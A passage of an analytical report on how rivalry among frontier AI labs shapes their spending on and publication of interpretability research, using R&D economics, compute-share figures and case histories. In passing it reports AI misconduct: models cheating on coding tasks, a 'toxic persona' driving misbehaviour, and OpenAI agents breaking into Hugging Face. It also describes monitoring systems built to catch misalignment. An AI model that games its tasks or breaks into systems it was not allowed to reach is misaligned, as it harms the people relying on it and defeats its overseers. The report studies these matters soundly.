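| 0.2 | 6.8 | 4.3 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 15.7 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 22.7 |

When β is 0.8, deciding on research jointly increases it by 61% and raises each firm's profit from 475 to 488, while the price falls from 64.5 to 61.2. Firms that also agreed on how much to sell would do even more research (8.5) but charge 72.4. In every row, even the better arrangement falls well short of what would be best for society.

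The extra profit gives firms a reason to cooperate without a subsidy. But once they have agreed, each would gain by quietly doing less than its share, so they need a way to check each other's contributions. Competition law must also allow the agreement.

In a correction to the paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) noted that generic research tends to leak more than applied development. A general method for finding features in a model is generic research, while an explanation of why one lab's model cheats on coding tasks is of little direct use to anyone else. Joint funding should therefore help most with general methods. The case for it is probably stronger when the research prevents accidents, because a safer rival is less likely to cause a scandal that hurts every lab.

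### Why copying still takes researchers

In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, a firm benefits from its rival's research without any effort. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in *Innovation and Learning* (1989) that a firm has to do research of its own to make use of what others discover. They called this ability absorptive capacity. In simplified form,

usable knowledge = own research + absorptive capacity × outside knowledge

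where absorptive capacity grows with the firm's own research. In their data on American manufacturers, research spending responded more strongly to opportunities from basic science, which is harder to absorb, than to those from applied science.

Suppose a lab would gain $100 million a year if it could use everything its rivals publish, and spending *M* million dollars on its own team lets it use a fraction *M* / (*M* + 30) of that research. The lab does best by spending about $25 million. If rivals publish twice as much, it should spend about $47 million. But some of what rivals publish will make the lab's own projects redundant, so more sharing could raise or lower its total spending.

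Interpretability seems to need a lot of absorptive capacity. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model does not describe another, so a lab that reads about the method must train new ones on its own models. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, a free set of interpretability tools from December 2025, shows how much work this can involve. DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters to make it, according to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*. The first version required less than a fifth as much stored data. InfoQ (2026) reports that tools spanning several layers needed specially written low-level code to keep the computation manageable.

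The models in that project have at most 27 billion parameters, and frontier models are probably much larger. Outsiders can't apply a method to a lab's model unless the lab gives them access to the model's activations. A lab that waits for others to publish therefore saves the cost of inventing a method, but it still has to pay people to apply it. This may be one reason every frontier lab has an interpretability team, though labs could also have these teams to attract customers and recruits.

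### What labs publish and what they keep

The technical paper *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes DeepMind's sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models. Transcoders are networks that resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate what a layer computes. The licence lets anyone reuse the tools, including commercially. VandeHei and Allen call the release the largest open set of such tools so far. The tools cover Google's open-weight Gemma models but not Gemini, the model Google sells.

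The team also wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had given lower priority to basic research on such tools. A lab loses little by releasing tools it no longer expects to build on. But DeepMind released the first Gemma Scope in 2024, before that change, so the change can't fully explain why DeepMind shares these tools.

Anthropic publishes unfinished work as well as full papers. In 2026 its researchers described the Jacobian lens, a method for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Outside researchers improved it and called their version the R-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) then built that improvement into a third version, the J++ lens, which revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the earlier two. They released the code and a demonstration on Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Because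 Anthropic had published the first version, people it didn't employ could improve it, so publishing can benefit the lab that does it as well as its rivals.

DeepMind has become more guarded with other research. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the lab had introduced tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, 2025, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, is the network design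 behind today's language models. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research.

The restrictions could affect interpretability research that reveals faults in models. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind had held back work showing weaknesses in Google's models and in OpenAI's. Other labs also guard their faults and trade secrets. In October, Stan (2026) reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish.

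Secrecy may make it harder for a lab to recruit. Nolan cites figures from the data company Zeki on hiring for research and advanced engineering across Europe, Africa and the Middle East. DeepMind's share of these hires was 49% in 2022–23 but only 18.6% three years later. Zeki's researchers think DeepMind's publication rules may have made it less attractive. But rivals were also offering more cash and shares that could soar in value, and some staff disliked DeepMind's shift towards products, so the figures don't show how much the rules mattered.

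Labs probably share interpretability methods more freely than methods for building better models, although nobody has counted what they keep private. The researcher Nur Ahmed told Xu (2026), for an article in *China Science Daily*, that a company gains little by disclosing a technical advance in AI, whereas a drug company can publish a finding and still protect it with a patent. Google patented parts of the transformer, but another researcher told Xu that nobody pays Google for the design. Publishing an interpretability method gives up much less revenue, and it still helps the lab attract recruits and improve its reputation.

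Counts of formal papers are a poor guide to how open the labs are. Xu describes a study in which John Ioannidis and colleagues examined 317 AI companies worth over $1 billion. More than half had never taken a leading role in a scientific paper or preprint, and only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more. The study did not track blog posts and technical reports, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes much of its work.

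Labs publish interpretability methods, often with demonstrations on open-weight models, but say less about what they find when they apply those methods to the models they sell. Rivals can therefore learn how to look for a fault without learning that another lab has found one.

### If labs shared their capability findings

Using the race model, Gan finds that if every lab published all its capability findings at once, the labs would slow down to the pace of the common rule. They would then all work from one shared frontier, which moves at a speed set by their average research effort.

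Sharing findings removes both causes of racing. No lab can get ahead of the others, so moving faster no longer improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. The hazard externality also disappears. Research that would have brought one of three labs forward by a month now brings all three forward by about a third of a month, and adds about a third of the danger that a full month would add. Each lab therefore faces the same trade-off as the whole industry.

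In Gan's baseline, the takeoff period would then last 69 months, the same as under the common rule. If the labs kept their findings private but speed no longer affected who won the prize, they would devote 0.33% of compute to capability research instead of 0.06%, and the period would last 55 months.

The result holds only if labs publish everything immediately. A delay gives the publishing lab a head start, and with Gan's values, a six-month head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.6. Labs could also keep some research private, and Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who would read everything the labs published. No lab has a reason to go first, because a lab that published alone would give away its findings and get nothing back. A strong objection to publishing everything is that it would also help developers who take fewer precautions than the frontier labs.

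Publishing only safety findings would not have the same effect, because each lab would still have a private lead to gain. Gan's hurdle for accepting a month's delay would stay the same. Gan does not model this policy directly, but sharing safety findings should work much like making safety research more productive, which Gan does examine:

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if labs kept their old speed | Compute on capability research | Risk after labs adjust | Part of the gain lost |
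|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | none |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

The risk falls in every row, but the labs also race faster, which cancels between a quarter and a third of the improvement. At the higher productivity, an extra month of delay reduces the risk by less, so racing labs have less reason to wait.

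### When safer technology encourages more risk

People who feel safer may take more risks, an effect known as risk compensation. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) argue that this effect can cancel or even reverse the benefit of safety research. They model rival states deploying risky technologies such as AI weapons, but the same logic could apply to labs.

Suppose a lab can release a powerful model or a cautious one. The powerful model would earn $10 billion more, and the cautious one has a 2% chance of causing a disaster that would cost the lab $50 billion. The lab releases the powerful model if its chance of disaster is below 22%, because an extra 20 percentage points of risk cost the lab exactly $10 billion. The effect of safety research then depends on how far it goes:

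- If it cuts the powerful model's risk from 25% to 20%, the lab switches to that model, and the actual risk rises from 2% to 20%.
- If it cuts the risk from 25% to 1%, the lab also switches, but the actual risk falls from 2% to 1%.
- If it cuts the risk from 15% to 10%, the lab was already releasing the powerful model, so the actual risk falls by the full 5 points.

In Stafford and colleagues' more complicated model, each side's knowledge grows by chance, and in each period a side can wait, deploy its most capable version or deploy a weaker one that it understands better. The stronger version is more likely to win the contest and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides. In one example with low enmity, neither side deploys its strongest version when the risk of doing so is above about 20%, but both always do when it is below about 17%. A small safety improvement that lowers the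 risk from the higher range to the lower one therefore makes a disaster more likely overall.

The reversal happens only when rivals are holding back a dangerous technology and a safety advance is large enough to change their minds but too small to make the technology safe. It is less likely when enmity is high, because the rivals would deploy the technology anyway, so any safety improvement lowers the risk. In the invented example, if the powerful model earned an extra $15 billion instead of $10 billion, the lab would release it at any risk below 32%, so cutting the risk from 25% to 20% would make the release safer without changing the lab's decision.

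Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety findings until they can reduce the danger substantially. They also suggest working on the safety of a weaker technology so that rivals will choose it over a stronger one. They don't claim that sharing safety research is generally harmful.

How far this applies to frontier labs is uncertain. A lab in a close race that already releases its best models promptly can't release them much sooner, though it could still develop the next one faster. Risk compensation matters more for models or uses that labs are holding back, such as letting AI agents run research without supervision. If a probe made such agents somewhat easier to monitor, a lab might give them much more freedom.

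The models have also drawn objections. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on an online forum, thought its model described real labs poorly. The writer replied that the essay was meant to explain the logic, not to argue that the effect occurs in any particular field. Gan's model produces a partial offset but no reversal, perhaps because its labs adjust their speed gradually and cannot jump between two versions of a technology. It also does not support the idea that labs would be more careful if safety research went badly. When safety research is three-quarters as productive as in the baseline, labs spend 95% of their compute on capability research, and the risk rises to 89%.

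Interpretability research can also change how dangerous a lab believes its model is, and false reassurance is worse than no research. In the example above, if a flawed study convinced the lab that a 25% risk was only 20%, the lab would release the powerful model and raise the actual risk from 2% to 25%.

### Whether interpretability speeds up capabilities

Some AI safety researchers worry that interpretability helps labs build more capable models. The best-known example began with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), in which Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described small circuits that let a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used tasks based on such circuits to find out why state-space models, an alternative to the transformer, were worse at language. They then designed a layer that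 could do those tasks. A small model that combined this layer with two ordinary transformer layers predicted text better than a transformer of the same size.

This shows that interpretability can guide the design of new models, but not that the effect is large. Most of the progress that labs have explained publicly came from more compute, better data and new training methods, none of which required understanding a model's internals. In 2025 Lewis Smith and colleagues at DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests, which was one reason the team gave them lower priority. A tool that does poorly at such a task is unlikely to have sped up model development much. The result also weakens the case that sparse autoencoders make models safer.

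The public record may understate the effect. A lab that used interpretability to train a better model would have strong reason not to disclose it. Anthropic similarly redacted evidence from METR's assessment that could have helped other developers move faster.

Gan's figures give a rough idea of how much acceleration would outweigh a safety benefit. Near full speed, arriving a month earlier adds about 6% to the total hazard, whether the chance of catastrophe is 75% or 25%. An interpretability finding that sped up every lab by a month would have to reduce the hazard by about 6% to offset that increase. One that sped them up by a day would need to reduce it by only about 0.2%.

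A lab is more willing to fund interpretability research that also improves its models' capabilities, but less willing to publish it. It might withhold such findings to avoid speeding up a dangerous race or to keep its lead, and outsiders usually can't tell which was the reason.

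## How much labs invest in interpretability

No frontier lab appears to publish what it spends on interpretability. Outsiders have to estimate it from evidence such as a lab's papers, its staff, the compute its safety researchers use and its total research budget. These measures can move in different directions. A lab can publish less while hiring more, or double its safety compute while that compute shrinks as a share of its total.

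| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Which methods a lab works on, and how much other researchers use them | Internal tools and private findings |
| Staff | How many people work mainly on interpretability | Engineers on other teams who use its methods, and research by AI agents |
| Compute | How much hardware the research needs | Cheap methods such as probes, and the people who develop them |
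| Money | The size of the whole research budget | How the lab divides it |

Staff numbers are becoming less useful as a measure of investment because AI does a growing share of the research. In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Leading a task here means doing most of it from general instructions while people supervise. If interpretability researchers direct AI agents in the same way, a team can do far more research without hiring anyone, and its compute use will rise instead.

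### What Anthropic's 6% includes

The best public figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on 17 September 2026. From 13 to 20 July, safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development.

Anthropic considers its 6% compute estimate conservative, IT之家 reports. The estimate excludes work that advances both safety and capability, as well as the compute for safety classifiers, which are models that screen for dangerous content. The company added that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so safety's share of the effort may be larger than 6%.

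Neither IT之家 nor EconoTimes gives a separate figure for interpretability, and one is hard to infer because the published share excludes mixed work. For example, Anthropic might not have counted research into why a model cheats on coding tasks, since it helps both safety and sales. Yet competition for customers should encourage this kind of interpretability. If competition led the company to do more of it and less basic safety research, the published share could fall while total interpretability research grew.

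The two outlets disagree about another number in the disclosure. IT之家 reports that safety took about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research, while EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research took about 12% of all research compute. IT之家 is probably right, since its account of the method is much more detailed. In that case, safety's share of compute is about twice as large in AI-driven research as in research overall.

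One week is also a small sample, because a single training run can change safety's share of compute even when the safety work stays the same. Suppose a lab uses 6 units of compute on safety, 44 on small experiments and 50 on a large training run, which gives safety a 6% share. If the run ends and the lab uses those chips to serve customers, which the total doesn't include, the share rises to 12%. If the run doubles in size instead, the share falls to 4%.

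Figures published regularly would smooth out these swings. Anthropic calls its measurements prototypes, hopes to keep publishing them and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. It also published its methods so that other labs could use them (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

### What the share is worth in money

Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. About $4.1 billion went to research compute, $2.7 billion to compute for serving customers, and the remaining $2.9 billion to staff and everything else. Epoch worked from press reports and calls its estimates for Anthropic "somewhat speculative".

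Spending has since risen sharply. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about as much as the company spent on everything in 2025. If research took 60% of that, the same share it took of compute in 2025, it used about $6 billion, and 6% of that is $360 million. The table shows how the estimate changes with the two shares.

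| Safety's share of research compute | Safety compute per quarter if research takes 30% of all compute | If research takes 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | $120 million | $240 million |
| 6% | $180 million | $360 million |
| 12% | $360 million | $720 million |

Nobody outside the company knows how much of the $360 million goes to interpretability. If a tenth did, interpretability compute would cost $36 million a quarter, more than twice the $15 million for a team of fifty. Together, the compute and the team would cost about 0.3% of the quarter's revenue.

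The share of a lab's research compute that goes to safety can fall while the amount rises. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A lab whose research compute quadruples can halve its safety share and still double the compute its safety researchers get. That amount determines how many experiments they can run, but the share is a better guide to whether they can keep up with the models they have to study, since a lab with more compute also produces larger models faster.

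Anthropic's prospectus suggests that its interpretability research is not limited by cash. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, although it had also committed to roughly $800 billion of compute. A fifty-person team would cost less than 0.05% of the remaining cash each year. Chips and skilled researchers are scarcer, so competition is more likely to reduce interpretability research by drawing them into model development than by leaving the lab short of money.

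Company accounts are unlikely to show how much a lab invests in interpretability. Accounting rules in the United States require a company to disclose its total research and development expense, but not what it spent on each project. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. Epoch used these to separate spending on research compute (45% of MiniMax's expenses and 59% of Z.ai's) from spending on staff (15% and 23%). This breakdown is more detailed than what outsiders can get for most frontier labs, but it doesn't separate safety research from other research.

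### What the other labs disclose

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, do not appear to have published a figure comparable to Anthropic's 6%. OpenAI came closest in July 2023, when it promised a new safety team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team never received that much.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it referred to a fixed amount of compute. If a lab's compute triples every year, a fifth of what it has today will be 0.7% of what it has in three years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple that of 2025. One percent of the 2026 budget is about $500 million.

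At Google and Meta, even the total amount of AI compute is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had compute equivalent to 1 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips in late 2025. If DeepMind's safety researchers used the equivalent of 30,000, their share of its compute could be from 1.2% to 3%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that nobody outside the company knows how much of DeepMind's compute and research supports Google's ordinary business. A lab inside a large company could therefore make its safety share look bigger or smaller by changing what it counts as AI research.

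The labs would also need a common definition of safety work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest erring toward classifying work as capability research, since labs may relabel their work to get around a limit. They also think it matters little how the definition treats activities that use very little compute. These rules make sense for their purpose, slowing AI development, but they would measure interpretability badly. Probes use so little compute that they would hardly register, and research that also improves training could count as capability work. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants outside auditors to check what the labs report.

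### What the paper counts show

Paper counts are the only measure that covers several labs at once. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), by Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams, counts 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024 that could help prevent large-scale accidents or misuse. It sorts them into nine approaches, of which interpretability was one of the better represented.

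Because labs keep some research private, Delaney and colleagues also considered what a lab would gain from each approach. They asked whether it would improve the lab's reputation, help it with regulation or make its models more useful. They identified three areas with few or no papers where they did not expect the incentives to improve much:

- building deliberately misaligned models in order to study them
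- the safety of many AI systems interacting
- designing AI to be safe from the start

Interpretability was not on this list, which fits the argument that customers, recruits and reputation give labs some reason to fund it. But the count ends in mid-2024, and the researchers relied on their own judgement about incentives.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) searched much more broadly in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. After a keyword search, they used a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability, a category that included bias, privacy and ordinary performance testing. They split the credit for each paper among its authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half an OpenAI paper. The table covers all the generative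 AI research, including papers unrelated to safety.

| Institution | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Other totals in the same study would make these shares 20% and 14%, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the companies' share is higher either way. Their safety papers were concentrated in two categories, alignment and testing. The study grouped interpretability with transparency in a separate category.

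That category is a poor match for interpretability research. It was too broad because it covered anything that made AI more understandable or accountable. It was also too narrow, because each paper could belong to only one category and the language model classified papers by title and abstract. A paper that used a model's activations to detect deception might well have counted as alignment, since the definition of alignment included deception.

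The citation data are incomplete. They leave out about 13,000 citations of a 2022 OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which would have raised OpenAI's total by nearly three-quarters. Strauss and colleagues also gathered papers and research blog posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites but not from Meta's, so they probably undercounted Meta's work.

Strauss and colleagues worried that companies neglected the harm AI does once people are using it, not that they did too little interpretability research. They found that only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with subjects such as misinformation, medical use or persuasion. They contrasted Anthropic's interpretability work with its reports of criminals misusing Claude, and argued that the company had not done enough research on stopping this misuse. A lab has a commercial reason to prefer interpretability research, because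 a paper about features inside a model is less likely to help someone sue the lab than a paper about harm to its users.

*How much of AI labs research is safety*, a later LessWrong post, estimates the share of safety work in what three labs published up to 2025 and reports a very robust downward trend at Anthropic. It used 86 items from Anthropic, 59 from OpenAI and 233 from DeepMind, which a language model sorted by title alone. The writer suggests that Anthropic may be doing as much safety research as before while publishing more about its products. In that case, safety's share of publications would fall because the total grew, just as a large training run lowers safety's share of compute.

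### The interpretability teams

Labs do not routinely publish the size of their interpretability teams, so author lists are often the best guide. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's 2025 paper on circuit analysis, had 27 authors. That suggests a team of a few dozen at the time, although author lists can include people from other teams and leave out team members who were working on other projects.

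Google DeepMind produced Gemma Scope 2, whose data and training requirements suggest substantial engineering support. At OpenAI, Leo Gao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 in 2024. In 2025 they trained small models in which most connection weights were zero, which made their circuits easier to understand. Researchers at Meta have used circuit analysis to detect mistakes in a model's reasoning. xAI has published very little interpretability research, though that doesn't show how much it does internally.

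In one online discussion, a commenter counted citations of recent interpretability papers and expected Anthropic and Google DeepMind to rank ahead of OpenAI, and all three far ahead of everyone else, under almost any definition. The commenter admitted the search was crude. The ranking matches what the labs have released, but it measures public influence, so a lab that used interpretability only to debug its own models would score close to zero.

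Job advertisements could give more current evidence. Epoch AI archives Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings every day, so anyone could count those for interpretability researchers. The count would measure planned growth rather than current team size, and it would miss people who move from other teams within the lab. It would still be an easy way to see whether hiring for interpretability keeps up with hiring in the rest of the lab.

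### Why comparing labs does not isolate competition

Suppose every lab published accurate figures and Anthropic turned out to spend three times as large a share on interpretability as Meta. This would show very little about competition, because both labs sell into the same market. Write a lab's interpretability share as

*I* = *a* + *b* × *C* + *u*

Here *a* is what the lab would spend because of its founders, owners and mission, *C* is how intense competition is, *b* is the effect of competition and *u* is chance. If *C* is the same for both labs, then

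*I*₁ − *I*₂ = (*a*₁ − *a*₂) + (*u*₁ − *u*₂)

The effect of competition, *b*, cancels out, so the gap between the two labs' shares would be the same whether competition cut both shares by half a percentage point or raised both by half a point.

The labs differ a great deal in governance and funding. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic will generally be able to choose a majority of the company's board. After the share offering, the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz notes that they can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Google and Meta can pay for AI research out of advertising profits and have no comparable trust.

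Anthropic's interpretability research is older than its products. One of its founders, Chris Olah, had led interpretability research at OpenAI, and Anthropic published a long paper on transformer circuits in December 2021, more than a year before it released Claude. Competition for Claude's customers can't have started that programme, though it may have affected how the programme grew. Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' research priorities partly to commercial incentives and partly to a belief that AI threatens human survival, and their data cannot separate the two.

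The labs face somewhat different rivals. Anthropic, for example, depends more on business customers than Meta does. But labs choose their markets, and a lab whose founders care about reliability may choose both to sell to banks and to study its models closely. A correlation between the two would then reflect the founders' preferences. The causation could also be reversed, if interpretability research is what wins the banks' business.

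A more informative comparison would follow the same labs through an event that increased competition for some of them much more than for others. Suppose a cheap new model takes customers from a lab that earns most of its revenue from coding. That lab's interpretability share falls from 1.0% to 0.8% of research compute over the next year. At a lab that sells little to programmers, the share rises from 0.5% to 0.6%. The estimated effect of the extra competition is the difference between the two changes:

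(0.8 − 1.0) − (0.6 − 0.5) = −0.3 percentage points

Each lab's founders and mission stay the same throughout, so they can't explain changes in how much it invests in interpretability. Becker and Milbourn used similar reasoning in their study of credit ratings.

The method assumes that without the new model, both shares would have changed by the same amount. That is a strong assumption with only five labs, each of which may be starting a huge training run or losing a senior researcher at the time. Labs also learn from one another, so if the first lab published less, the second might have to do more research of its own, and the estimate would exaggerate the effect. Several such events would be much more convincing than one.

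The comparison would need figures for interpretability alone, defined the same way at every lab and covering at least several months before and after the event. Research that serves both safety and capability should be reported separately, so that a move from basic research to debugging doesn't look like a cut. Anthropic's measurement of a single week in July could become the first entry in such a record, but only if the company repeats it and its rivals publish their own.

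## What changed as rivalry intensified

No lab has published its interpretability spending from before and after a rival caught up with it. But several episodes since 2023 can serve as rough tests, because the gap between the leading labs narrowed sharply over that time. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no competitor clearly matched it until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus a year later. By November 2026 the two companies' best models scored the same. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames a deep rift between the two companies for something like a race to build ever more powerful models.

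On the crowding-out view, a lab under pressure takes compute and staff away from interpretability to build and release models sooner, whereas on the quality-competition view, it does more interpretability research because it needs reliable models and doesn't want to look worse than its rivals.

| Episode | Dates | What to expect if rivalry crowds out interpretability | What to expect if labs compete on quality |
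|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | July 2023 to May 2024 | Products get the scarce chips | OpenAI keeps the team or moves its work closer to products |
| Interpretability spreads between labs | 2021 to 2024 | Labs leave the research to others | Rivals start or enlarge programmes once one lab benefits from its own |
| Anthropic's promise to stop if it can't give enough assurance about risk | September 2023 to February 2026 | Anthropic drops the promise when rivals are close | Anthropic keeps it because customers value it |
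| DeepMind's and Anthropic's teams change direction | 2025 to December 2026 | Long-term research shrinks | Research turns to faults that customers notice |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July to October 2026 | OpenAI adds the cheapest safeguard | OpenAI also adds tools that examine its models' internals |

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI was already doing interpretability research when it set up this team. In May 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write explanations of what each neuron in a much smaller model, GPT-2, responded to. Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) made automated interpretability part of a larger plan. The company wanted to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use it to align far more capable systems. OpenAI planned to check this automated researcher by searching for bad behaviour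 and examining its internals. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them. Interpretability was therefore only one planned use of the promised 20% of compute.

The Superalignment team never got near the 20% of computing power that OpenAI had promised, according to about six people interviewed for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more chips in between, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. Later reporting by the *New Yorker*, as described by Tech Brew, put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining staff of about 25 to other work.

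OpenAI had never said how quickly it would provide the compute, so it's hard to tell how far behind its promise it was by then. One of Kahn's sources said the pledge could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. If the 20% had been spread evenly over four years, the team would have received a little over 4% in the ten months before it closed. The reported 1% to 2% is about a quarter to a half of that, although the two figures may not be shares of the same total.

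Leike's explanation was that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which fits the crowding-out view. Office politics is another explanation. Sutskever had voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after Altman returned. Sutskever never went back to work, and nobody else on the team had the standing to win arguments over compute.

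One source disagreed, saying the shortage had existed from the beginning. If so, it started when OpenAI's lead over its rivals was largest, so close rivalry is a poor explanation for it. ChatGPT was growing very fast in 2023, and chips were scarce across the industry. A monopolist with a hit product and too few chips would have faced the same choice between serving customers and supplying researchers.

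OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took the case for this move seriously but thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would emphasise testing models under development much more than theoretical work for future ones. This looks like the shift towards product-related work that quality competition should produce, but a company would also say this after closing a long-term research team.

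Interpretability research continued at OpenAI. Leo Gao and colleagues published their large sparse autoencoder for GPT-4 in June 2024, a few weeks after the team closed. In 2025, OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to study why a model trained to give wrong answers in one narrow field began to misbehave in others. They found a "toxic persona" feature that could increase or reduce the misbehaviour. By late October 2026, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), probes were the first layer of the system that monitors the company's own use of its models, followed by an AI reviewer, an investigating agent and human staff.

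However, the company lost safety researchers. Fortune (2024) lists Bills and Jeffrey Wu, who both worked on the GPT-2 neuron study, among those who had left by August 2024. Wu and Dan Mossing, another author of that study, are named on an Anthropic interpretability paper from May 2026. When researchers move to a rival, the field loses less than one lab's cut suggests.

### Did Anthropic start a race to the top?

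Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that competition can raise standards. In what he calls a "race to the top", one lab shows how to develop AI responsibly and its rivals feel they have to follow. He used interpretability as an example in a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said that Anthropic had worked on it for years without any commercial use, and that other companies then took it up, some because the research inspired them and others because they worried about looking less responsible. When people joined Anthropic because of interpretability, he said, he encouraged them to tell the labs they had turned down why, and those labs soon had interpretability teams too.

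The dates support only part of this account.

| Date | Lab | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | Google | Chris Olah and others develop ways to picture what image-recognition networks respond to |
| March 2020 | OpenAI | Olah's team begins to publish studies of circuits in image models |
| December 2021 | Anthropic | Olah and colleagues publish their first long paper on transformer circuits |
| January 2023 | DeepMind | Researchers release a tool for building small transformers with known circuits |
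| May 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 explains GPT-2's neurons |
| July 2023 | DeepMind | Researchers apply circuit analysis to a model with 70 billion parameters |
| October 2023 | Anthropic | *Towards Monosemanticity* uses sparse autoencoders on a small language model |
| April 2024 | DeepMind | Researchers publish an improved sparse autoencoder |
| June 2024 | OpenAI | Researchers publish a sparse autoencoder for GPT-4 |

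Google and OpenAI both did interpretability research before Anthropic existed, and Olah worked on it at each in turn. The field's early spread between companies happened at least as much because Olah changed jobs as because rivals copied a successful programme.

Anthropic's influence on methods is much clearer. DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and its own account of that work, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), measures its progress from the publication of Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*. Posts by Kramár, a team member, also shift from studies of how a model stores facts to a series on sparse autoencoders.

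But good ideas also spread without commercial rivalry. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, who were not at a frontier lab, published similar results with sparse autoencoders a few weeks before Anthropic did, and university groups, which don't compete for customers, also took up the method. We can't tell from the dates whether DeepMind and OpenAI followed because the science looked promising or because they feared losing recruits and reputation.

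Labs that follow a leader all suffer if the leader's method disappoints. Suppose a method has a 30% chance of working. If three labs all choose it, the field has a 30% chance of success. If they choose three unrelated methods with the same odds, the chance that at least one works is about 66%. A race to the top could therefore increase the amount of interpretability research while narrowing the range of methods.

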